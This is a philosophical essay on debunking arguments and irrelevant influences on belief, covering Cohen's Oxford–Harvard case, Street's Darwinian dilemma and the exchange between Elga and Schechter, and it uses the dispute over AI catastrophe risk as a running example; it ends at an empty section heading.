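# Can one check an argument independently of the influences that shaped one's own standards?

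## Judging an argument on its merits

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses support because of how people came to hold it. Such arguments are familiar from disputes over religion and politics, and both sides use them in the dispute over whether advanced AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. Suppose a believer, who thinks the risk is substantial, first met the case for it in a student reading group where most members already accepted it. A doubter, who thinks the risk is not substantial, has spent ten years in an engineering department where the senior people treat the subject as science fiction. When someone tells each of them, "You only think that because of the people around you," both reply that they know who their friends are, but they read the argument, thought it through and judged it on its merits.

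That answer, the merits reply, may well be true, but people in reading groups and engineering departments teach each other standards as well as conclusions. They learn what a good argument looks like, how far to trust a long chain of reasoning about a machine that nobody has built, and how likely to consider a catastrophe before hearing the argument for a particular one. If someone learned both a conclusion and the standards for testing it from the same people, an argument that meets those standards may support the conclusion less than they think.

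All of this applies to people too. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) recalls arguing with a very religious friend. They traded objections, but each found the other's answers unsatisfactory and neither changed her mind. Schoenfield then said that her friend would not hold all these beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else. The friend had thought of this before, and it troubled her deeply.

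### Oxford or Harvard

Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to a story G. A. Cohen told about himself in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he was about to leave Montreal for graduate school and could choose between Harvard and Oxford. Some of his teachers advised Harvard, but he chose Oxford because going to Europe seemed much more exciting than going to Massachusetts. He had no opinion about which place had the better philosophers.

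At Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic truth is true just because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried". A synthetic truth depends on something more, and "all bachelors are tetchy and demanding" would be one if it were true. People there stopped listening to visitors who said that God is everywhere but couldn't say which kind of truth this was.

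In his second year Cohen read "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", in which the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe something just because he wanted to. So he worked hard at Quine's arguments, with the help of several articles against Quine and one or two that leaned toward him, and decided that the arguments were not good. This is a very conscientious example of the merits reply.

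Philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident, or that each group had reached its own teachers' view by reasoning independently. He thought that students in each place found the reasons for the local view more persuasive because they heard them from a teacher they knew. So in some sense of "because", he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, and that is no reason to think the distinction sound.

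Saying that Cohen had thought about his beliefs would be a poor answer to him, because he granted that. *Paradoxes of Conviction* makes explicit that the beliefs he had in mind have "passed the test of reflection". His other example is a pair of identical twins who grew up apart, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each has heard her sister's arguments before and knows how to answer them. Each also realises that if the two had swapped homes, they would very probably have swapped churches. Both may have reflected well, and both may be right in what their faiths have in common. But neither can honestly say that better evidence or better thinking explains why she holds her view *rather than her sister's*, because only her upbringing explains that.

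Cohen turned this into an argument with three premises. First, it is not rational to believe something over a rival view when you know you lack good reason to prefer it. Second, you lack good reason to prefer it when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those of someone who holds the rival view. Third, many people who keep the beliefs they were raised with can come to see that they differ from their rivals because of upbringing, not better grounds. It follows that these beliefs are irrational. Cohen found the argument hard to fault but was not sure it was sound, and he still thought Quine was wrong.

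Cohen noted that the third premise has limits. Someone who grew up learning that the earth is round can admit, without being troubled, that a flat-earth upbringing would have made him a flat-earther, because he can reasonably say that his grounds are overwhelming. Much then depends on whether a dispute is more like the one over the earth's shape or more like the one between the twins' churches. In the AI dispute, the believer and the doubter could each sincerely claim to be in the round-earther's position, which is partly why the merits reply is hard to assess there.

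### What the influence acts on

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. The school that Cohen attended is such an influence on his belief. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Elise's birth in San Francisco has no bearing on whether her views about gay rights are true, but it does bear on beliefs about where she was born. An irrelevant influence need not be harmful. A childhood among careful people may give someone excellent habits of thought and still be an irrelevant influence on most of her later beliefs.

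A person's standards are her ways of weighing evidence and arguments. They include her prior probabilities (how likely she takes a claim to be before she sees the evidence) and her views about which kinds of reasoning are good. Schoenfield treats a set of standards as a function from bodies of evidence to states of belief, which the person expects to lead her towards truths, so nobody experiences her own standards as a bias. In Vavova's example, one person values explanatory power above every other virtue in a theory while another puts simplicity first, so the same evidence may lead them to different theories. Brian Barry gave Cohen the example of two people who see the same play and agree about its good and bad points, but disagree about how good it is because they give those points different weights. Cohen replied that each may comfortably stick to his verdict if he thinks himself the better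 judge of plays, but he found it peculiar for them to persist if both put the difference down to mere background.

The last two terms are first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question at issue, while higher-order evidence is about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with the example of a pilot, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the victim still feels clear-headed, and she knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The gauges and maps are her first-order evidence about the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence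 because it bears on how far she should trust her calculation, not on how much fuel she has. Learning that one's view matches the view of one's friends or one's graduate school may also be higher-order evidence, though philosophers disagree about whether it is and about how to define the term.

An influence can affect a person's thinking in at least three places.

Members of a community usually hear its own case in a more sophisticated form than the opposing one. Cohen considered whether this could solve his problem, since perhaps Oxford had the deeper case for the distinction, but he gave up the idea because he could be pretty sure that Harvard had an equally deep case against it. Such differences can also be hard to see. Alvin Goldman, whose point Schoenfield discusses, observes that two people rarely share all their evidence, and that even jurors at the same trial bring different lifetimes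 of experience to it. Schoenfield accepts that this explains some disputes but doubts that it explains all of them. Paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have mostly read the same books and papers, and it would be odd to attribute their disagreement to unrelated differences in their lives, such as where they buy groceries.

People don't always apply their own standards carefully. Someone may value consistency but hold inconsistent beliefs because of wishful thinking or a poor memory. She may accept a weak step in an argument because a friend wrote it. These are mistakes by her own standards, and she would agree if someone pointed them out.

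**What her standards are.** Here she makes no slip at all. The influence has set the weights themselves, and she applies them faithfully.

The merits reply usually appeals to a second, more careful look at the same argument, though wider reading is the obvious remedy for one-sided exposure to arguments. A made-up calculation shows how much a second look can change each reader's conclusion. Suppose that before reading a certain paper, the believer gives the danger a probability of 50 per cent and the doubter gives it 2 per cent. Both read the paper too fast, take two of its experiments to be independent, and conclude that the evidence is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the believer moves to about 91 per cent and the doubter to about 17. Stung by the remark about their friends, both reread the paper, notice that the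 two experiments used the same data, and cut the factor from ten to four. The believer comes down to 80 per cent and the doubter to about 8.

By rereading, both caught a real error and fully corrected it. They are still 72 points apart, entirely because they started from 50 and 2, numbers that appear nowhere in the paper. If each took the starting number from colleagues, more rereading will not help. They could examine the starting numbers, but they would have to do so using the rest of their standards, which may come from the same colleagues. Sharon Street's argument that reflection cannot remove an influence that has also shaped the reflection begins from this difficulty.

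Cohen's story does not show whether he gave his teachers' reasons more weight than his own standards allowed, or whether his teachers had changed his sense of what a good philosophical reason is. He read on both sides, though more against Quine than for him, and he worked hard. His own explanation, that reasons impress students more when they come from a teacher they know, fits both possibilities equally well.

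### Two kinds of debunker

Saying "You just believe that because ..." can be harmless. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) starts with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. A debunker, by contrast, points to a cause that seems to be no reason for the belief.

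White distinguishes two claims the debunker might then be making. The first is that *learning* about the cause removes the justification. On this account, Cohen may have been fully justified as a student and lost that justification only when he noticed the pattern. The second is that the cause kept the belief from ever being justified, so Cohen's belief would have been unjustified even if he had never noticed the pattern.

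The merits reply does better against the second debunker, who says that a belief never had any basis except the company the believer kept. An honest record of having worked through the arguments is at least the right kind of answer to that charge. The debunker can insist that work done with shaped standards, meaning standards that a person holds at least partly because of an irrelevant influence, never justifies anything. But everybody's standards came from somewhere, so this objection seems to leave nobody with justified beliefs about much. The record is less useful against the debunker who appeals to what Cohen has now learned, because it can be accurate in every detail and still leave open what he should believe today.

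White also separates two ways in which learning what caused a belief can matter. It may merely prompt a reassessment. Someone who learns that she picked up a view at school goes back to the arguments and decides on the basis of what she finds, and the view's origin is then no longer relevant. Or the discovery may itself be evidence against the belief, in which case it still counts after she has looked again and found nothing wrong. The pilot's altitude is an example of the second. The pilot can redo her sums, but she will still be short of oxygen, so getting the same result should not reassure her much.

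People who give the merits reply usually treat the accusation as a prompt to check the argument, and answer that they checked it and it held up. Ronald Dworkin went further and denied that they have anything else to answer for. If the reasons are good, he suggested, a person can count it as luck that her upbringing inclined her towards them. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. A man who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is. (Vavova goes on to defend a principle about which reasons one may use in such a reassessment.) Her objection looks decisive against Dworkin's general claim, but it does not show that the influence of a reading group is much like that of a hypnotist.

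White and Vavova also disagree about what the news would be evidence *of*. White holds that Cohen's worry is really about disagreement. Even if Harvard had no graduate students, Cohen could reasonably expect that any it admitted would come to reject the distinction, and White thinks this imagined disagreement should trouble him. Vavova thinks the worry is about reliability, and that disagreement is only one way of discovering a problem with it. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would dissent, but everyone would still have reason to worry on finding out. Vavova's view seems stronger here, and it matters for anyone whose whole circle agrees with them.

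We can grant everything the merits reply asserts about the believer and the doubter. They read both sides, rechecked the argument, and made no mistake that either would recognise as one. But if irrelevant influences shaped the standards by which a person judged an argument, does that person's favourable verdict still support the argument's conclusion, and how strongly?

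## Street's argument that reflection cannot remove a shared influence

The philosopher Sharon Street has given the best-known argument that careful thinking cannot undo an influence that also shaped the standards used in that thinking. The influence is natural selection, and her subject is value: what is good, what is wrong, and what we have reason to do. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues against realists about value. A realist, in her sense, holds that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, which include desires, feelings of approval, unreflective pulls towards or away from things, and considered judgements. For example, a realist will say that Hitler was morally depraved, and that this would still be true whatever he or anyone else thought, even after long reflection. An antirealist holds that truths about value depend,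 in the end, on what we value.

### From natural selection to value judgements

A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs, and one that treated kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young, so neither would leave many descendants. Human values look much as one would expect from such selection. Across cultures and periods, people tend to think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay kindness, and that someone who harms them on purpose deserves to suffer for it. Hardly anyone thinks that we owe more to strangers than to our children, or that altruists deserve punishment, though both views are logically possible.

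Street thinks that whether someone accepts these judgements, such as that we ought to help those who help us, probably depends more on culture and upbringing than on genes. Our ancestors could inherit only "basic evaluative tendencies", unreflective pulls that need no language. A bird feels some pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee seems to feel that a companion's grooming calls for a favour in return. Much later, people with language began to reflect on such pulls, endorsing some and fighting others.

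To show how much our morality depends on evolved pulls, Street imagines that we had evolved more like lions. Males would often have felt a strong urge to kill offspring that were not theirs, females would not have held it against them, and our considered morality would presumably have been very different too. She admits that this is speculative, and argues only that if her account of the biology is roughly right, realists face a serious problem.

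Realists have to explain how the pressures that shaped our values relate to the independent truths about value. Either there is some relation or there is none, and Street argues that realists can accept neither answer.

### The boat and the compass

Suppose there is no relation between the pressures of natural selection and the truth about what is valuable. Then letting natural selection shape one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and leaving the boat's course to the wind and tides. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce are very unlikely to also be the true ones. The realist would have to conclude that most of our value judgements are probably false, which Street considers far-fetched.

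The obvious objection is that rational reflection may have corrected for the influence of natural selection on our values, since people have argued about ethics for thousands of years. An individual makes the same reply when they admit that something influenced their view but say they have since judged it on its merits.

Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she denies that it gives them an "uncontaminated tool" for separating true values from false ones. When people reflect on their values, they judge some of them by others. Someone who wonders whether it is fair to favour her own children has to rely on a view about fairness, and she can question that view only by relying on something else she values. In this procedure, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, people adjust particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Street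 argues that if the values people started with were mostly mistaken, so were the values they used for checking, because those came from the same set.

Reflection can make someone's judgments consistent without removing a shared influence on them, as an invented example shows. Ana thinks that her daughter's pain matters ten times as much as a stranger's and twice as much as her cousin's, and that her cousin's pain matters twice as much as a stranger's. Then she notices that the last two judgments imply that her daughter's pain matters four times as much as a stranger's, not ten. She is surest about the ten, so she decides that her cousin's pain must matter five times as much as a stranger's, which makes her judgments consistent.

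But suppose everyone's pain matters equally, so that all three ratios should be one. Then Ana had all three wrong at the start and still does, and her view about cousins is now further from the truth. Lowering the ten to four would also have made her views consistent and would have brought her closer to the truth, but consistency gave her no reason to prefer that change.

Suppose Ana also believed, more firmly than she held any of the ratios, that being related to her cannot change how much a pain matters. Consistency would then have corrected all three ratios to one. So Street is a little quick to infer that the judgements we use in reflection are as bad as our judgements overall because they are a subset of them. A mostly bad set of judgements can contain some good ones, and someone who happens to hold those most firmly can use them to correct the others. But the realist needs a reason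 to expect that the true judgements will be the firmest, and it is hard to see what that reason could be if selection had nothing to do with the truth.

Some philosophers think they can identify moral judgements that evolution did not distort. Most people find it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. Peter Singer traces the reluctance to push to our evolutionary past, in which all killing happened at close quarters, but he attributes the judgement that one should save the greater number to reason, and so trusts it. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, replies with a point from Guy Kahane. If selection gave us a limited altruism towards those around us, and people reasoned from there to an impartial altruism towards everyone, then the impartial version has a suspect origin too. Singer needs evolution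 to undermine the reluctance to push but not the impartial judgement, and the biology doesn't obviously support that division.

### Could selection have led us to the truth?

The realist can instead say that evolution helped us recognize what is valuable. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that, just as cheetahs evolved speed, humans may have evolved an ability to respond to reasons. On this "tracking account", our ancestors came to value their children's lives because those lives really are valuable and recognizing this gave them an evolutionary advantage.

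Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who felt that they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived. The feeling linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it would have worked whether or not it was true. This "adaptive link account" needs no independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is easy to see how noticing a predator helps an animal survive but hard to see how noticing a truth about value would. And it explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse. A realist who rejects that tendency can hardly say that we have it because it is correct.

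Our grasp of value may, however, be a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics must be, since selection never favoured astrophysicists. Street answers that such a specialised ability is about as likely to arise by accident as the human eye, and that if it did not arise by accident, the realist must return to the tracking account. This answer may be too quick, because general intelligence did take people a long way in astrophysics, and a realist may hope that it did the same in ethics. But astronomers also had telescopes, and a realist would need to say what plays that role in ethics.

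### What should go

Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than stop trusting our values. She thinks that breaking one's bones is bad and that we know it. Selection led us to judge broken bones bad, rather than equipping us to detect some independent badness in them, and that judgement holds up when we examine it in light of everything else we value. If that is all it takes for the judgement to be true, the match between our values and the truth is no coincidence. An antirealist can still say that some value judgements are mistaken. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment, for example, is wrong if his judgement would not survive a thorough examination in light of his other values.

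On this view reflection works after all, because its job was never to reach a distant island.

Street adds that the dilemma does not depend on Darwin, because any cause of our value judgements can raise it if it meets two conditions. Its influence must be extensive enough that a realist who called it distorting would end up a sceptic, and there must be a better scientific explanation of its effects than that it tracked the truth. A school or a group of friends could easily meet the second condition but would seldom meet the first, because people have already formed many of their standards when they join. Cohen, for example, had learned to argue in Montreal before he learned at Oxford to care about the analytic-synthetic distinction.

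### Questions of fact

Street does not extend the dilemma to ordinary facts. The best explanation of why our ancestors formed beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs has to mention those things, because they could injure or kill our ancestors. For such beliefs, the tracking account is the better explanation. So even if scientists, like moralists, test their beliefs against their other beliefs, they need not suppose that most of the beliefs they started with were wrong.

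They can also check their beliefs by observation. Someone who grew up believing that a river is shallow can wade into it, but Ana cannot observe how many strangers a cousin is worth. Observation can bring people close to agreement even when they started far apart. Suppose the believer and the doubter start at 50 per cent and 2 per cent again, but now have five independent observations, each four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The believer ends at 99.9 per cent and the doubter at about 95 per cent.

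That result depends on their agreeing that each observation is four times as likely if there is danger. If the doubter's standards make each one only one and a half times as likely, the same five observations take the doubter to about 13 per cent. Both have updated correctly by their own standards. People can use observations to correct their starting beliefs only if they have some view of what the observations show, and they can pick up that view from colleagues too. So Street's point about tools has some force in factual disputes, though less where observations are plentiful and easy to interpret.

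Street's antirealism, however, does not help with questions of fact. Someone who has doubts about the origin of her values can become an antirealist and keep them. Nobody can do this with a belief about a river, or about whether a machine will kill people, because the truth of such beliefs does not depend on anyone's attitudes. People whose standards on a question of fact were shaped by such influences have to accept that they may be wrong.

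### Starting from the badness of pain

Several realists answer Street by using a claim about value to explain why selection would have led us near the truth. David Enoch, whom Vavova quotes, needs only the premise that survival is "at least somewhat good". If it is, then by making us value whatever helps us survive, selection made us value things that tend to be good, without anyone having to detect that they were good.

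In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune makes a similar argument from pleasure and pain, but he does not assert the premise that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Suppose the premise is true. Selection led our ancestors to pursue food, sex, social standing and the welfare of their children largely by making these things pleasant, so the things it led us to value are usually good. Now suppose the premise is false. Then a huge number of ordinary beliefs are false, including the belief that root-canal surgery goes better with an anaesthetic. We would be badly wrong about value whatever theory we held, so this is no objection to realism in particular. Skarsaune concludes that realism faces no special problem in either case.

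This covers only the values that selection gave us through pleasure and pain. Skarsaune thinks our other inherited tendencies are weaker, and he points out that people do overcome them. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, and Nietzsche rejected admiration for altruists. Skarsaune concedes that this part of his case is less conclusive.

Street anticipated the appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation is a pain partly because the creature who has it takes it to be bad. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and Street would say that it is no longer a pain. If so, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, and the realist can't use pain as an example of something bad independently of attitudes. Skarsaune answers that Street has defined realism so strictly that hardly any realist fits. Thomas Nagel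 and Parfit both treat the sufferer's dislike of the sensation, or wish to be rid of it, as part of being in pain, yet both hold that anyone who is in agony and judges it not to be bad is making a mistake. Skarsaune seems right, since Street's argument doesn't refute the view that Nagel and Parfit actually hold.

The more serious objection is that these replies are circular. Selection would have led us to think pain bad and survival good whether or not they were, so a realist who relies on those judgements is relying on the ones in doubt. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares the realist to a patient whose optometrist suspects that he is colour-blind. The patient points at a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his eyes must be fine.

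Skarsaune's version technically avoids this charge, since he never says that pain is bad. But he concludes only that the realist's values are either mostly right or badly wrong, without establishing which. To get any reassurance, she has to add that pain *is* bad, which is one of the judgments in question.

Still, some starting points are better than others. Everyone in the dispute, Street included, thinks that pain is bad. Cohen, by contrast, might have argued at Oxford that the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound and Oxford teaches it, so Oxford evidently trains people well. That argument has the same form as Enoch's but is much less convincing, because people at Harvard rejected the claim it starts from. A believer who trusts her reading group because it was right about AI, or a doubter who trusts his department for the same reason, is closer to Cohen's case than to Enoch's.

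### Can we tell that we are off course?

In her own objection in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova asks what would show that our values are unreliable, rather than trying to show that they are reliable. She first separates two demands that a debunker might make.

A debunker might demand that we give up any belief unless we have good independent reason to think it true. But we have no such reason for trusting our senses, since we can check one sense only by using another. This demand would therefore require us to give up all our beliefs about the world, including our belief in evolution, and that result doesn't depend on evolutionary theory. The debunker might instead demand only that we give up a belief when we have good reason to think it mistaken. Vavova accepts this demand, but the debunker must then supply that reason.

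The supposed reason for doubt is that selection favoured useful values, not true ones. That suggests error only if the two differ, as most of us think they do. For example, suspicion of people who look different may have helped our ancestors, but we think racism is wrong. That is a moral judgement, however, and the debunker has told us to set those aside. If we set them all aside, then for all we know morality consists in surviving and having as many children as possible, and selection was an excellent guide to it. If we may keep a few, we can say that pain is bad, see that selection led us to at least that truth, and use what we know to correct the rest. Vavova concludes that we get no reason for general doubt either way, because we cannot tell that selection has misled us without some assumptions about what is right.

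One might object that we can recognise a hopeless method without knowing anything about the answer. Vavova considers someone ignorant of American history who tries to find out who the nineteenth president was by drawing a name from a hat that holds all 45. This person should expect to be wrong, since her chance of being right is about 2 per cent. Vavova replies in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that this person already knows that drawing names has no connection with who held the office, whereas whether natural selection has any connection with moral truth is what is in dispute. She thinks two sealed boxes are a better comparison. If you have no idea what is in either, you cannot say how likely it is that their contents match.

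This seems to show that the evolutionary story alone cannot make our values *probably false*, but it is less clear that we may hold them as confidently as before. Someone who has no idea whether her boxes match is in a poor position to be confident that they do. Vavova would say that this brings back the demand for independent proof, which nobody can meet for anything. Calibrationists think that confidence should follow one's expected reliability, and Koon (2021) argues that if they are right, debunking arguments against moral realism are fairly secure. The dispute about Darwin therefore depends partly on how people should respond to higher-order evidence in general.

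Vavova also concludes from her objection that, as a rule of thumb, the more a debunking argument tries to undermine, the weaker it is likely to be. She contrasts the evolutionary arguments with a study in which employers favoured applicants with stereotypically white names over applicants with stereotypically black names whose CVs were otherwise identical. The study is good evidence of error because we already accept that a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job. It casts doubt on only one kind of judgement, so we can still use many others to assess whether that doubt is justified.

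Anyone who uses Street's argument to debunk the merits reply faces a trade-off. Reflection helps least when an influence has shaped every standard a person has, because she has no unaffected standard to check the others against. But for the same reason, she can't recognise that the influence led her astray. If a critic says that a doubter's colleagues taught her to overrate one kind of argument, she can examine the charge and may have to accept it. The charge that they supplied all her standards is more alarming, but much harder for her to assess.

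### Does the debunker lose her own reasons?

Natural selection presumably shaped our standards of reasoning as well as our morals. If a debunking argument also applies to those standards, it seems to undermine itself. Vavova objects that if the debunker gives us reasons to believe that our beliefs about reasons are untrustworthy, we cannot trust the reasons she gives.

In a later paper, "Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons", Street accepts that the argument also applies to inductive reasons for belief. Every tiger that people have met ate meat, and we take this as a reason to believe that the next one will. Street argues that this habit of reasoning spread because it gave our ancestors true beliefs about tigers, not because they perceived an independent truth about what is a reason for what. She therefore becomes an antirealist about reasons for belief too, and holds that what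 we have reason to believe ultimately depends on our attitudes.

Selim Berker's class handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) calls this move heroic and then criticises it. Street argues in part that nobody has a belief unless he treats evidence of its truth as a reason for it. She imagines Ben, who announces that there is intelligent life on the moon because the idea amuses him. Ben is only playing and doesn't believe what he says. So, she argues, the rule that one should believe according to the evidence is part of what believing is, and nobody could get it badly wrong, whereas people could if it were an independent truth. Berker answers that the story shows only that Ben has no real belief about the moon. Ben might weigh evidence normally when he does philosophy and still mistakenly conclude that the moon's lack of water is no reason to think it lifeless.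 If people can be wrong about the rule in this way, Street has not shown that it depends on their attitudes.

Even if Berker is right, Street does not necessarily undermine herself. She offers a different account of what makes evidence a reason, without asking anyone to stop using it. She can keep using it in the meantime, just as she keeps avoiding broken bones. Her argument against realism about value also seems not to depend on any particular values. She imagines an alien who shares none of our values but still follows and accepts the argument. She admits that the alien must share our standards of reasoning, and says that a full answer would have to deal with that complication.

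The tiger example matters more to the merits reply than the dispute about realism does. A person who says that she judged an argument on its merits needs her standards to lead her to true beliefs, but she need not claim that they match some independent truth about reasons. Selection gives some assurance that the simplest standards do lead to true beliefs, because animals that learned nothing from meeting a tiger were less likely to survive. The believer and the doubter share those simple standards, and both expect the next tiger to eat meat. They differ over how far to trust a long argument about something that has never happened, and their ancestors' survival never depended on getting that right. Their only assurance about their standards for judging such arguments comes from their teachers, their colleagues and whatever checking they have done since.

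## Influences that break one's standards and influences that set them

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) asks how much confidence people should lose when they learn that an irrelevant influence affected how they weigh evidence. He answers that they should lose some if the influence put them at risk of breaking their own standards, and none if it only gave them the standards they have. If he is right, someone who learned her standards from her teachers would have to worry only if they also put her at risk of breaking those standards. This would help anyone who gives the merits reply, because she would need to show only that she had applied her standards properly.

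### One school, two descriptions

Elga takes Cohen's choice between Oxford and Harvard, lets a coin toss decide it, and fills in the details in two different ways.

In the version called Same Standards, both universities teach the same standards, but students at each are too easily impressed by the local experts. A Harvard student accepts steps from Quine that she would reject from anyone else, and an Oxford student does the same for P. F. Strawson, who defended the distinction. A student who learns this should become less confident, since she has probably reasoned in ways that she herself thinks are bad.

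In Different Standards, students at the two universities come to hold different basic standards and then apply them perfectly. They agree with their teachers because they judge arguments as their teachers do. Elga thinks that a student who learns this has no new reason for doubt, because nothing suggests that she has reasoned badly by her own standards.

Elga explains the difference with the example of a pilot who may be short of oxygen. In his view, standards are just beliefs about good and bad ways to reason. When the pilot notices her altitude, she therefore gets evidence that her conclusion that she has enough fuel conflicts with her beliefs about how to reach such a conclusion. Even if she did the sums perfectly, she would be unreasonable to stay confident in them. Elga jokes that if graduate schools work as in Same Standards, the American Philosophical Association should send new students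 the warning about hypoxia that pilots' magazines print, since graduate school and hypoxia would both make their victims feel more relaxed and confident as they took effect.

A real reading group may both set a new member's standards and break them. Suppose it teaches her to take long arguments seriously but also makes her lenient towards her friends' arguments. She is 80 per cent confident in the group's main conclusion, and she works out that leniency accounts for 15 points of that. Elga would have her lower her confidence to 65 per cent. If another group would have taught her standards that left her at 10 per cent, that is no further reason to lower it.

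### Is the rest just scepticism?

Elga admits that he would find it unsettling to be in Different Standards, and he thinks the feeling comes from an argument he calls Chance of Error. The Harvard and Oxford views are so far apart that at most one is justified, so the student had at least a 50 per cent chance of ending up with an unjustified view. She has no independent reason to think she was lucky, so it would be unreasonable for her to be confident that she was.

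He compares it with an argument he calls Possibility of Error, which has nothing to do with schools. Some sets of beliefs are unjustified even though they fit together perfectly and look fine to the person who holds them. Nobody has an independent reason to think her own beliefs are not like that, so nobody can reasonably be confident that they aren't.

Both arguments go from "no independent reason" to "no good reason". Anyone who accepts that step has to be a sceptic about nearly everything, whether or not she went to graduate school, and any way of blocking it works against both arguments. Elga doesn't offer one. He claims only that news about one's school makes an old sceptical worry more noticeable without making it any stronger.

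However, the two arguments seem less alike than Elga needs them to be. Possibility of Error starts from the fact that a mistake is possible, while Chance of Error starts from an estimate of how likely a mistake was. A cook can ignore the mere possibility that her kitchen scales are wrong. She can't ignore that possibility once she learns that half the scales from the same factory are faulty, even though her independent reasons for trusting her scales were no better before she learned this.

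Elga considers a similar objection. Suppose you learn that someone tossed a coin while you slept, and that if it landed tails, they put your brain in a vat and fed it exactly the experiences you would have had anyway. Replying that luckily the coin must have landed heads would be feeble. Elga agrees that you should be seriously unsure how it landed. But he thinks people can always treat how things look as raw material and correct for it, as drivers do with a side mirror that makes other cars seem further away. This differs from a judgement someone reaches after considering everything, because she may have nothing left to correct it with.

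Elga supports this with the story of Jill and Jack, twins whose parents tossed a coin when the twins were infants. Because of how it landed, Jill got a treatment that made arguments for God seem more persuasive, and Jack got one with the opposite effect. The parents tell Jill this and show her the drugs and a film of the injection, so she should believe them. The treatment also affects the opinion she reaches after taking it into account. So whatever she ends up thinking about God, she should think the toss is partly responsible. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement while believing this about it, then no reasonable person could learn what Jill has learned. Elga finds that absurd and concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to say that one got lucky.

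But Jill could believe her parents and stop having a view about God. Perhaps the drug makes that impossible for her, but then the story is about what she can do rather than what would be reasonable. Elga's argument is much harder to resist for someone whose *whole* way of judging came from a coin toss, because she would have no other standards to rely on in suspending judgement. Jill's treatment affected only how she judges arguments about God, so she can still use the rest of what she knows about drugs, coins and persuasion.

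### Schechter's demand for an explanation

In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter replies to Elga by first pointing out how many other arguments would fail if Elga were right. Some philosophers object that if numbers existed outside space and time, independently of our minds, nothing would explain how we come to be right about them. Street's dilemma for realists about value is a similar objection. On Elga's view, both kinds of realist can reply that they followed their own standards and were lucky. Schechter thinks we would need a very good reason to dismiss all these arguments so easily, though he doesn't treat this as a refutation of Elga.

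His main objection is that Elga has overlooked cases in which a person has followed her standards faithfully, and one of those standards is to lower her confidence when she learns of such an influence. Although she had made no mistake before learning of it, she would make one now by keeping her confidence unchanged.

Schechter thinks that most of us hold a standard like this. We prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents, and it is a striking fact if someone is generally right about a whole subject. Suppose a man picks next week's ten winning horses by sticking pins in the racing pages, and tells us that his list is correct. He can't expect us to accept luck as the explanation. Someone who believes that her standards are reliable, and also that she got them by a coin toss, is in a similar position. She can relieve the tension by doubting that she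 got them that way, by denying that her reliability is striking, or by doubting that she is reliable. In many cases she is under some pressure to do all three, and if she becomes less sure that she is reliable, she should also become less sure of the conclusions she reached.

Schechter also argues that Elga is wrong about what causes the unsettling feeling. Suppose there are many coherent sets of standards for some subject, only one of them correct, and you believe that God gave you yours. In one version of the story, God gave you the correct set because he wants people to know the truth. In the other, he picked a set by tossing coins. In both versions, you know that there are coherent alternatives and have no independent reason to think that your set is the correct one. If Elga were right, both should be equally unsettling, but the coin tosses are clearly worse. Schechter thinks this is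 because in the first version you can explain why you would have got it right. That explanation wouldn't impress a sceptic, but it is reassuring by your own standards.

Elga could answer that his view already covers a person who ignores her own standard about explanation, because she is breaking her standards. This seems right, but it limits who can learn about the coin and stay as sure as they were. If most people hold the standard that Schechter describes, then most people who apply their standards perfectly will lose confidence when they hear about it.

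Schechter leaves room for an exception for our most fundamental rules of reasoning. Some philosophers, including Elga, have argued that nobody can rationally have less than full confidence in her most fundamental rules, because she would have to follow rules that told her not to fully trust them. Schechter finds this hard to reject but doesn't endorse it, since it would suggest that we can't rationally debate whether those rules are correct. So he remains neutral about whether learning of an accident should make us doubt them.

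### Three strange upbringings

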